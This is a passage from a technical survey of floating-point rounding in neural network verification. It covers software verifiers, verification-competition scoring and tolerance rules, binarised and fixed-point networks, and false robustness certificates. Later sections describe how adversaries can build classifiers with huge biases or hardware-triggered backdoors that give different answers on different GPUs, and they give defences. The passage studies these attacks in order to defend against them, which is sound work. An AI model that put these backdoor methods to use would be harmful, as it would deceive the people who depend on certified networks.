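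The researchers tried to fix this by adding the source code of these functions from MUSL, an open-source C library. The table shows results for all 912 tasks before and after the change:

| Verifier | Correct answers | False proofs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 → 354 | 0 → 0 | 121 → 25 |
| Pinaka | 115 → 123 | 0 → 0 | 82 → 5 |
| ESBMC | 162 → 147 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 3 |
| CPAChecker | 37 → 46 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 17 |
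| PeSCo | 49 → 46 | 10 → 27 | 0 → 18 |
| 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer together | 59 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |

The library code removed most of the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka, but it gave every tool more code to analyse. CPAChecker and PeSCo answered more tasks and got many of the extra ones wrong. The last three tools returned "unknown" for every task.

A few of these apparently wrong answers may be correct for MUSL, because the expected answers assume that library functions round correctly, which MUSL's don't always do. The researchers ruled this out for ESBMC's three false alarms by running the code on the reported inputs.

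C99 leaves the accuracy of basic operations such as addition to the implementation, so even a correct proof holds only if the compiled program rounds as the verifier assumed.

### Changes in the tools since 2018

*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version of the benchmark, with 32 networks and 607 properties. The benchmark became part of the 2024 software verification competition, and tool developers told the researchers informally that they had fixed many errors in response.

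The researchers also ran old versions of ESBMC on the new benchmark:

| Competition year | Correct answers | False proofs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

In 2023, more than a third of the properties that ESBMC reported as proved were false. The jump in 2022 came from a programming error in a proof method unrelated to floating point, and nobody noticed the error until the first benchmark appeared. A verifier that models every rounding exactly can still be unsound, and a checked proof would also guard against such errors.

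NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined the competition for the 2026 edition. Some tools have improved since, but less than after the first version.

### Making rounding disappear

Jia and Rinard's proposal from the previous section avoids most of this work by using coarse values and rounding each sum to the nearest possible value. For activations in steps of s0 and weights in steps of s1, it requires s0s1 > 2E, where E is the largest implementation error.

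A worst-case value of E can make the steps impractically coarse. In the digit classifier used earlier, with 784 pixels and weights of at most 0.05, the float32 error bound for the first layer was about 0.0018. If the pixels had steps of 1/256, the weights would need steps of more than 0.9, so they would all have to be zero.

Using powers of two as the step sizes solves this. If the weights are multiples of 1/1,024, every product is a multiple of 2^-18, and no sum exceeds about 10.2 million of these steps. Float32 exactly represents every whole number up to 2^24, or about 16.8 million, so the additions never round, whatever their order, and E is zero for any program that adds up the products directly. However, each weight can then take only 103 values. Later layers may need even coarser steps, because their inputs can be larger.

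### Binarised networks

Jia and Rinard describe binarised networks as an extreme case of this approach. Each weight is −1 or 1, or 0 if training has removed the connection, and each hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron computes s = x1 + x2 − x3 and turns on if 0.5s − 0.8 is at least 0. Then s must be at least 1.6, which means at least 2 because s is a whole number, so the neuron turns on only when x1 and x2 are 1 and x3 is 0. The deployed program must use the same whole-number threshold, because evaluating the original formula in floating point could give a different answer when the result is close to zero.

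Earlier verifiers for binarised networks were even slower than those for real-valued ones. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) made verification much faster by changing both the solver and the training. Its SAT solver handles each threshold directly by counting how many inputs are known to be true or false, instead of translating it into many clauses. This solver change alone made verification over 100 times faster.

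The training sets most weights to zero and spreads the zeros evenly across the layers. On one MNIST network, this cut the mean solving time to 0.002 seconds, from 756 seconds with a method that produced about as many zeros but few in the first layer. The training also favours low thresholds, which are easier for the solver.

The table compares small binarised networks with real-valued networks of the same architecture, which other researchers had verified with a MILP solver.

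| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Test accuracy, binarised / real-valued | Verified robust accuracy, binarised / real-valued | Mean time, binarised / real-valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.44% / 98.68% | 89.29% / 94.33% | 0.016 s / 5.47 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.31% / 97.33% | 66.42% / 80.68% | 0.015 s / 7.12 s |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | 46.58% / 61.12% | 26.13% / 45.93% | 0.027 s / 66.08 s |
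| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 37.75% / 40.45% | 18.93% / 20.27% | 0.033 s / 60.67 s |

Jia and Rinard call the verified robust accuracy of binarised networks comparable to that of real-valued networks in most cases, but on CIFAR10 with the smaller perturbation it is almost 20 points lower. With larger networks on MNIST and a perturbation of 0.3, the binarised network had the higher verified accuracy, 77.59% against 59.6%, partly because the MILP solver timed out on 24.1% of the images for the real-valued network. The real-valued proofs also aren't protected against rounding errors, so some of them could be false.

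In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) encode binarised networks as a MILP and test this on MNIST and an aircraft collision avoidance controller. Their results suggest shorter verification times may justify the difficulty of training such networks. However, a floating-point MILP solver brings back the tolerances that a SAT solver avoids.

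### Fixed-point code with a guaranteed error

Fixed-point arithmetic is a less drastic option. It stores each number as an integer with an implied binary point, so with 20 binary digits after the point, consecutive numbers are 2^-20 apart. The program still rounds, but the size of the error doesn't depend on the size of the number. Small devices can run such code without floating-point hardware.

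Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, present Aster, a tool that generates fixed-point C code for ReLU networks. The user supplies the real-valued network, the input ranges and the largest acceptable error in the output. Aster then works in three steps:

- It uses interval arithmetic to find how many digits each value needs before the binary point.
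- It solves a MILP to choose the number of digits after the point for each layer, so that the worst-case errors add up to less than the limit.
- It works out how many extra digits each sum needs internally. A sum of 500 products needs 10 more than its result.

The final sum is correct even if running totals overflow, as long as it fits, because the integers wrap around. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 127 + 1 becomes −128, and subtracting 1 gives 127 again.

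Aster's errors can be around 10^-9, far below the default tolerances of MILP solvers such as Gurobi, so Lohar and colleagues used SCIP with its tolerances set to 10^-15. Users don't have to trust SCIP, because a program using exact arithmetic could recompute the error bound for the digits SCIP chose.

Aster was tested on 18 controllers for systems such as cars, drones and aircraft, with 60 to 44,545 parameters. It produced code for 15 of them with an error limit of 0.001 and for 14 with a limit of 0.00001. For the three controllers where it failed at the looser limit, the intermediate ranges were around 10^9, too wide for the available digits. Aster succeeded on one of these three when the range of a single input was narrowed from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129].

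The smallest network took less than two seconds and the largest almost four hours. For a car controller with 3,500 parameters, Aster took 50 seconds, while the general-purpose tool Daisy took 2.8 hours. On a reconfigurable chip, Aster's code for that controller ran in 27 clock cycles, and Daisy's took 178. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) takes a similar approach using linear programming, but the number of constraints limited its tests to small networks.

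Aster guarantees that the code's output stays within a bounded error of the real-valued network's output. It doesn't prove that a controller is safe, so a separate safety proof must allow for an error of that size. It doesn't yet handle classifiers, for which a small error in the scores matters only if it changes the predicted class.

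## How does the verification competition judge counterexamples that depend on rounding?

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, usually has no list of correct answers. When one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample and check its output. If that output is very close to the boundary between satisfying and violating the property, the verdict can depend on the machine that runs the network.

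### Scoring and the burden of proof

Each task in the competition consists of a network in the ONNX format, a property in the VNN-LIB format and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. The organisers group related tasks into benchmarks and scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

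One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so guessing should raise a tool's score only if more than about 94% of the guesses are right. But because the burden of proof is on the tool that reports a violation, a false proof is penalized only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

In 2026, for example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties in a benchmark of vision transformers. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the properties that a standard attack could refute, and no tool found a counterexample to the rest. ACT therefore scored 100 and α,β-CROWN 61.5. The competition had no way to test ACT's proofs, though all of them may be correct.

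Other teams sometimes find errors that the scoring misses. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the α,β-CROWN team found a soundness problem in Marabou, which had finished third. On the vision transformers, Marabou passed the verification problem to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed where the teams expected counterexamples.

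### Replaying a counterexample

A tool submits a counterexample as a file containing an input and the output the tool computed for it. In 2024, some files had no output, and others had an output that differed from the one the organisers got by running the network in ONNX Runtime. The rules didn't cover these cases, so the organisers ignored the submitted outputs and used the ones from ONNX Runtime. They also published an alternative ranking that penalised missing or incorrect outputs.

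The competition therefore treats the network as run by ONNX Runtime as the deployed network. Most tools search for counterexamples with other software, often on a GPU, so they may compute a slightly different margin for the same input.

The competition has used common formats for networks and properties since 2021 and a standard format for counterexamples since 2022. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier editions allowed a counterexample to miss the specification by up to a fixed tolerance. The 2024 rules, as Brix and colleagues describe them, require a "valid" counterexample but don't specify a tolerance.

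### Two rankings in 2025

While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers noticed for the first time that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two rankings, the official one with zero tolerance and another that accepted a counterexample if it missed the specification by at most 10^-6.

Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the choice affected only fifth and sixth place. The number of errors changed much more, as the figures from Kaulen and colleagues for the main track show:

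| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, 10^-6 | Errors, zero tolerance | Errors, 10^-6 | Source of the extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 | – |
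| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |

The tolerance only allowed more counterexamples to refute other tools' proofs, and did not increase any tool's count of counterexamples. With zero tolerance, a near miss still earned its finder 10 points, and a tool that reported a proof of the same property also got 10. With the tolerance, the tool that reported the proof lost 150 points instead.

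Scores on each benchmark are scaled to the best tool's total, so the tolerance also affected tools whose own answers hadn't changed. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, NNV reported 190 proofs and had the top score under zero tolerance. With the tolerance, 19 of these proofs counted as errors, so NNV's total fell from 1,900 points to −1,140 and its score from 100 to 0. α,β-CROWN gave the same answers in both rankings, but its score rose from 67.9 to 100 because it was now the best tool. NNV's loss on this benchmark also explains why it fell behind nnenum.

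Most of the 433 extra errors provide little evidence about rounding in proofs. SobolBox, which accounts for 382 of them, samples inputs and looks for the most extreme outputs instead of proving anything. Its developer describes its "property holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound. On large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its 19 errors. Both tools' errors probably had causes other than rounding, and the tolerance determined whether the scoring caught them.

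PyRAT's two extra errors are more ambiguous. They came from MetaRoom, a benchmark that tests image classifiers under tiny camera movements. PyRAT ran on a CPU, where it offers a mode that is sound for the real-valued network. Its proofs could therefore be correct, with a smallest margin between zero and 10^-6.

SobolBox's extra errors all came from safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences. For 382 of the benchmark's 1,080 properties, every submitted counterexample failed the exact check, but at least one passed with the tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues attribute such cases to rounding on different hardware. Rounding of the inputs may also have contributed, because an attack often ends at a corner of the permitted region, and storing that corner in float32 can put it slightly outside.

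### The rule for 2026

Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule that treats inputs and outputs differently. The input must lie in the permitted region exactly, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on a CPU with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python. There are three possible results:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns 10 points and refutes any proof of that property.
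- If the output misses a violation by at most 10^-4, the counterexample still earns 10 points but can't be used to penalise another tool.
- If the output misses by more than that, or the input lies outside the region, the counterexample is invalid.

This prevents a tolerance from enlarging the input region or refuting a property that is true as stated. The organisers acknowledge that the definition of validity still depends on the implementation. The reference output is itself rounded, and specifying which software to use only makes the decision reproducible.

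The decision can also depend on the hardware, because the replay runs on the type of machine that each team chose for its tool. Ten of the 13 tools ran on one type and the other three on another, so the same borderline input could in principle refute a proof when one team submits it but not when another does.

### One counterexample under three rules

Suppose tool A finds an input that lies exactly within the permitted region and has a margin of −3 × 10^-7 on A's GPU, while tool B reports a proof that the margin is always positive. When the organisers replay A's input, they get a margin of +2 × 10^-7.

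| Rule | Does the counterexample pass? | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, zero tolerance | No | 10 | 10 |
| 2025, tolerance of 10^-6 | Yes | 10 | −150 |
| 2026 | Only with tolerance | 10 | 10 |

The first row follows the published scores. If the rules for disagreements were applied literally, A's answer would count as wrong and A would lose 150 points. This penalty would encourage tools to keep searching until they found a clearer violation, such as a margin of −0.001, which is likely to remain a violation on a different machine. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research on counterexamples that are robust in this way. But if −3 × 10^-7 is the lowest margin anywhere in the region, no clearer violation exists.

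The 10^-6 tolerance rewards A and encourages B to claim a proof only when the margin is comfortably positive. But if the smallest margin is +2 × 10^-7 in both the real-valued network and the replay program, B loses 150 points even though its proof is correct for both.

The 2026 rule avoids that penalty by giving points to both tools, even though their answers contradict each other. It also has a wider tolerance. If the smallest margin is 0.00005, the property holds, and ordinary rounding in a small float32 network would rarely change that, but a tool that reports a violation at that point still gets 10 points.

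If the organisers replayed the input on A's GPU instead, the margin would be −3 × 10^-7. Tool B would then lose 150 points under all three rules.

### Results in 2026

α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 and had no counted errors. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT came third, also without errors.

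The organisers counted 1,135 errors in the main track, but the count includes missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers. One tool, Agate, accounted for 955 of these. Its developer blames a last-minute bug that made the tool's counterexamples invalid.

NeuralSAT had 94 errors, including 86 on safeNLP, and nnenum had 58, including 54 on safeNLP. Neither tool had any errors on safeNLP in 2025, even with the tolerance. The new exact check on inputs is a likely reason for the difference, especially since NeuralSAT's entry lists the same code version in both years. The published totals don't show whether these errors were rejected counterexamples or false proofs.

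The penalties reduced NeuralSAT's score on safeNLP to zero. If the 86 answers had counted as correct, it would have scored about 97 there and taken third place from PyRAT.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Two benchmarks, SAT-ReLU and SoundnessBench, have answers known in advance, so a false proof can be detected even if no tool finds a counterexample.

SAT-ReLU, which the tests of JET described earlier also used, turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true", and the question is whether any choice of values satisfies them all. The benchmark has 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without. Each network takes one number between 0 and 1 per variable and has two outputs:

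- The first output is at least 1 when the inputs are all 0 or 1 and solve the puzzle.
- The second output is positive whenever any input is something other than 0 or 1.

A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so it solves the puzzle. A correct verifier therefore reports a proof for exactly the 50 puzzles that have no solution.

The second condition makes the benchmark sensitive to rounding. A ReLU network's outputs are continuous, and the second output here is positive at inputs arbitrarily close to any counterexample, so it can't be negative at the counterexample itself. In real arithmetic, it must therefore be exactly zero there. If rounding raises a verifier's lower bound on that output from 0 to 10^-9, the verifier excludes the counterexample and reports a false proof.

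SoundnessBench is a benchmark with image-sized inputs and hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it, drawing on *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues. In the 2025 version, all 50 properties were false, so every reported proof was an error. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. Both tools still received points for these proofs in the zero-tolerance ranking, because the organisers relied on submitted counterexamples rather than the known answers. The organisers said they would explore using known answers in future, and they repeated that plan in the 2026 report. Their longer-term goal is to require tools to produce checkable proofs.

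The 2026 version has 60 properties, and several tools proved 14 of them without penalty. Mixing true and false properties is a better test, because a tool that avoids errors by never reporting a proof can't get full marks. α,β-CROWN answered all 60 but lost first place on the benchmark because of one error.

These benchmarks have known answers, so they can expose a wrong result whatever its cause, but they don't identify the cause. A false proof could come from rounding, a solver tolerance, a programming mistake or a misread file. In 2026, for instance, a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple made 14 errors on SAT-ReLU. SuperSimple runs an attack and then bound propagation from the same library that α,β-CROWN uses, but α,β-CROWN made no errors there. The 14 errors could be false proofs that α,β-CROWN avoided through its additional methods, or counterexamples that failed the replay.

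## How much does rounding matter for certificates in practice?

The damage rounding can do depends on who chose the network and its inputs. A company that certifies ordinary photographs on its own network faces tiny errors that nobody is trying to exploit. An attacker who can submit inputs can search for ones that the verifier barely certifies. An attacker who supplies the network can make the rounding errors much larger.

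### Ordinary inputs on an honest network

Murray looked for false certificates that an ordinary user might encounter. For each test image that the formally verified certifier accepted at the standard radius, Murray searched for a nearby image, also with 8-bit pixels, that the float32 network put in a different class. The search found none for the MNIST, Fashion MNIST or CIFAR10 networks.

The search could have missed some, but Murray's other results limit how many. If the certifier that allows for rounding accepts an input, the certificate is true of the deployed network, provided the software follows the standard error model. Any false certificates must therefore be among those it rejects:

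| Network (float32) | Inputs certified when ignoring rounding | Share of these certificates that could be false, worst-case bounds | The same, with float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons wide | 82.88% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
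| CIFAR10 | 46.12% | 59.0% | 28.6% |

On MNIST, at most 9 of the 9,574 certificates can be false. On CIFAR10, 1,317 of the 4,612 certificates remain in doubt. Loose error bounds probably explain most of these, since the search refuted none of them.

Ordinary inputs usually have far more margin than rounding can remove. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors classified a clothing image as a shirt with confidence 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave 0.98742346. The logit of a class with probability p exceeds every other logit by at least ln(p / (1 − p)), which is about 4.4 here. This is more than two million times the difference between the processors, which changes the figure by about 1.6 × 10^-6. The smallest margin in a certified region is lower than the margin at its centre, but it would have to be lower by a similar factor before an error of this size mattered.

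False certificates are more common when the certifier returns the largest radius it can, as with the linear classifiers described earlier, though such radii are usually only slightly too large.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker can look for inputs where two classes are almost tied. In another of Schlögl and colleagues' examples, the Intel processors classified an image as a shirt with a confidence of 0.50000011, while the AMD processor classified it as a coat with 0.49999996. Möller and colleagues showed in 2025 that math libraries can disagree even on inputs made up of whole numbers, which ordinary image files can store.

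The same approach produces false certificates, as the attacks by Jia and Rinard and by Murray showed. The certified radii in Murray's counterexamples grew with the unit roundoff:

| Format | Certified radii with a counterexample |
|---|---|
| float64 | 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |
| float32 | 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
| float16 | 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 |

Changing one 8-bit pixel by a single step moves an image by 1/255, or about 0.004. The float32 radii are about 2,000 to 100,000 times smaller than that. The largest float16 radius is large enough for about five such pixel changes.

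Jia and Rinard's false certificates had ordinary radii, but the margin was almost zero at the edge of the certified region. An attacker who can choose the input could pick one that narrowly fails certification and get a wrong class without exploiting rounding. A false certificate gives the attacker an extra advantage only if the system treats certified inputs differently, for example by acting on them without human review.

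### A network supplied by an adversary

Murray's networks with huge biases look normal in ordinary tests. The MNIST version has a test accuracy of 98.33%, against 98.40% for the original, and the certifier that ignores rounding still certifies 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search refuted 0.25% of these certificates, compared with 2.5% for Fashion MNIST and 7.9% for CIFAR10. These figures are minimums, because the search can miss counterexamples. Backdoors can do far more damage, as in the precision-dependent classifier from Szász and colleagues.

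An attacker can also exploit rounding without huge weights. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) made ImageNet classifiers classify the same image differently on different Nvidia GPUs. Their attack first adjusts the weights until a chosen image lies almost exactly between two classes. It then tries many versions of the network, each with reordered additions or five flipped bits in the weights, until two GPUs give different answers.

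The attack worked in at least about 94% of attempts for every pair of GPUs, except one pair that gave identical results on one type of network. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. Running a float32 network in mixed precision, which does some of the work in a shorter format, reduced the attack's success rate to 10–25%.

This attack changes predictions but does not by itself produce a false certificate at a useful radius. The chosen image has almost no margin, so a correct verifier would not certify it. Murray's biased networks are harder to detect with a real-valued verifier because their real margins stay almost the same.

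As a defence, Möller and colleagues recommend training the network a little further on clean data. A single training step cut the attack's success rate to 6% or less, but it also changes the weights, so the user has to verify the network again.

### Margins and errors in lower precision

The digit classifier from the section on error bounds, with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, shows how much the number format matters. Its scores can't exceed 392, so no margin can exceed 784. The table gives the worst-case rounding error in the margin, which is twice the error in one score:

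| Format | All arithmetic in that format | Sums in float32, results stored in that format |
|---|---|---|
| float64 | 8 × 10^-11 | – |
| float32 | 0.042 | – |
| float16 | about 420 | 0.8 |
| bfloat16 | about 24,000 | 6.2 |

The last column assumes that each neuron adds its products in float32 and rounds once at the end. A hidden neuron's sum is at most 39.2, so rounding it to bfloat16 changes it by at most 39.2 × 2^-8, or 0.153. The float32 additions contribute another 0.002. The output layer can multiply this combined error by 10, giving 1.55, and rounding the score adds about 1.54. Each score can therefore be wrong by up to 3.1, and the margin by up to 6.2.

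If the smallest real margin in a region is 1, the property holds in float32, and in float16 with float32 sums. It may also hold in the other low-precision cases, but these bounds can't prove it.

Actual errors are usually much smaller. For example, *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports that float16 and bfloat16 errors never changed which output was largest in its trials. Such trials don't cover inputs an attacker chooses.

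Certified accuracy can fall to zero when a user moves to float16. Like Murray's certifier, GPUPoly accepted no test images when Murray set it to allow for float16 rounding. On three of the five networks, GPUPoly's bounds were too wide to determine the class of even an unperturbed image. Murray suggests modelling accelerators that add float16 products in float32, which in the example above reduces the bound from 420 to 0.8.

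Converting a float32 network to a shorter format also rounds its weights, so the converted program runs a slightly different network. In the bfloat16 example with float32 sums, rounding the weights would roughly double the bound.

Conversion to 8-bit integers raises the same issue. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that when a conversion preserved accuracy, the margin predicted which inputs would change class. Faulty conversions also changed confident predictions. The study examined predictions rather than certificates, but it suggests that a large margin does not protect against a broken conversion.

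### When a safety margin works

A common remedy is to accept a proof only if the verified margin exceeds a small allowance. This is valid if the allowance covers the rounding errors of both the verifier and the deployed network.

Suppose a verifier reports that the margin is at least B throughout a region. The user needs two further facts:

- The verifier's error is at most V, so the real margin is at least B − V everywhere in the region.
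- At every input in the region that the deployed network can receive, its margin differs from the real one by at most E.

The deployed margin is then at least B − V − E, so the certificate holds if

B > V + E.

A verifier has V = 0 if it rounds every bound in the safe direction or computes a safe bound from a solver's multipliers. For the float32 digit classifier, E is 0.042, so a verified margin of 0.05 is enough to prove the property for the deployed network. A margin of 0.03 is too small to prove it, although the property may still be true.

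Murray's condition has the same form. The certifier starts from the margin that the deployed network computes at x, which may differ from the real margin by E_centre, so E_centre acts as V. E_region acts as E.

A guessed allowance doesn't work because it has no proven connection to V or E. Jia and Rinard, for example, chose an allowance of 3 × 10^-6 for MIPVerify's errors to speed up their attack. A wrong guess could only make their search less effective, but in a certificate it could lead to an unnoticed false proof.

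Adding the huge biases to the MNIST network increased its rounding errors by about six orders of magnitude but barely changed its real margins. A fixed allowance for rounding error could therefore be ample for the original network and far too small for the altered one. A user can distinguish the two cases only by calculating E from the weights and biases.

Another version of the remedy is to verify a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, but this may not increase the margin. Suppose the real margin is 10^-9 everywhere within 0.11 of an input. A verifier can correctly prove robustness at a radius of 0.11, but the margin within the claimed radius of 0.1 is still 10^-9, and a rounding error of 10^-7 can reverse its sign.

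### Is rounding negligible beside other problems?

Möller and colleagues note that people generally regard small numerical differences between devices as harmless. One argument for this view is that ordinary bugs do more damage. For example, bugs in ESBMC and in the Lipschitz certifier of Leino and colleagues led to many false proofs, and most of the errors counted in recent verification competitions probably had causes other than rounding.

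Hardware libraries contain faults too. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the outputs of 87,840 models on several accelerator platforms. One operator appeared to return wrong results on one platform, while all the other platforms agreed. That operator computes gradients, so the fault would affect training more than a deployed classifier.

Loose bounds can also matter more than rounding. Attacks showed that at least 33.4% of the CIFAR10 test images were not robust, and Murray's certifier accepted 46.1% when it ignored rounding, which left 20.5% undecided even in real arithmetic. Allowing for rounding lowered the share accepted by 13 to 27 percentage points. Rounding is therefore a serious obstacle to proof on this network, although the search found no certificate that was false because of rounding.

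The choice of property also matters. A proof that small pixel changes can't alter a digit's class doesn't cover rotations of the digit, even if the verifier handles rounding correctly.

Jia and Rinard, by contrast, argue that a verifier that doesn't account for floating-point arithmetic gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or networks, and that "Ad hoc patches or parameter tuning can not fix this problem." Voráček and Hein found little difference between sound and unsound smoothing certificates on ordinary networks, but they note that the lack of a counterexample is not a proof. They expect regulators to require robustness certificates for safety-critical systems, and compare the risk to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software detected emissions tests and faked the results.

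The evidence supports Jia and Rinard when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. Benchmark error counts are weak evidence about that case, because most benchmark networks and inputs were not designed to exploit rounding. Fixing every programming error would not protect against such a supplier, since a correctly programmed real-valued verifier would still certify Murray's biased networks.

Their claim is too strong in practice for a network that wasn't built adversarially. Murray's method confirmed 99.9% of the MNIST certificates for the float32 network, so nearly all of the original certificates were true, although confirming them required a proved error bound.

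### What the remedies cost

The costs below come from different networks and machines, so they show the scale of each cost and don't rank the methods.

| Remedy | What it makes safe | Measured cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding bound on the margin (Murray) | The certifier and a float32 or float64 network | 2–16 ms per image; 0.1 to 8.4 points of verified robust accuracy in float32 with float64 measurements | Fully connected networks; no certificates in float16 |
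| Directed rounding on a GPU (GPUPoly) | The verifier and a float64 network that adds in the same order | More than twice the operations; no certificates lost in float64 | Almost no certificates in single precision on four of five networks |
| Safe bounds from a solver's multipliers | The result of each linear program | One extra interval calculation per program | Doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network |
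| Exact fractions (Tobler and colleagues) | The certifier's own arithmetic | 17 minutes for an MNIST network, 19 hours for CIFAR10 | Doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network |
| Repaired randomised smoothing (Voráček and Hein) | The noise and its addition to the input | 9.87 seconds per CIFAR10 image instead of 9.82, if images share noise | Needs inputs on a fixed grid |
| Software verification | A C program, including its rounding | Up to 900 seconds per task; 11% of tasks answered correctly on average | Mostly very small networks |
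| Binarised network (Jia and Rinard) | A program that uses whole-number thresholds | 1.2 points of test accuracy on MNIST and 14.5 on CIFAR10, at the smaller perturbations | Needs a newly trained network |
| Fixed order of operations | Reproducibility of the deployed program | From 2–5% of matrix-multiplication speed to 61.5% of a language model's throughput | The verifier must follow the same order |

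Murray's method takes little enough computation for a user to run it on a network from an untrusted supplier. It certified nothing on the biased networks at the standard radii, so a buyer who required certificates would have rejected those networks. Murray expects that the theory already covers many convolutional layers.

For a small network, running inference in float64 may be the simplest way to reduce the rounding problem, since neither Murray's certifier nor GPUPoly lost any certificates in that setting. The user still has to check the error bound, because large enough biases can cause serious rounding errors in float64 too.
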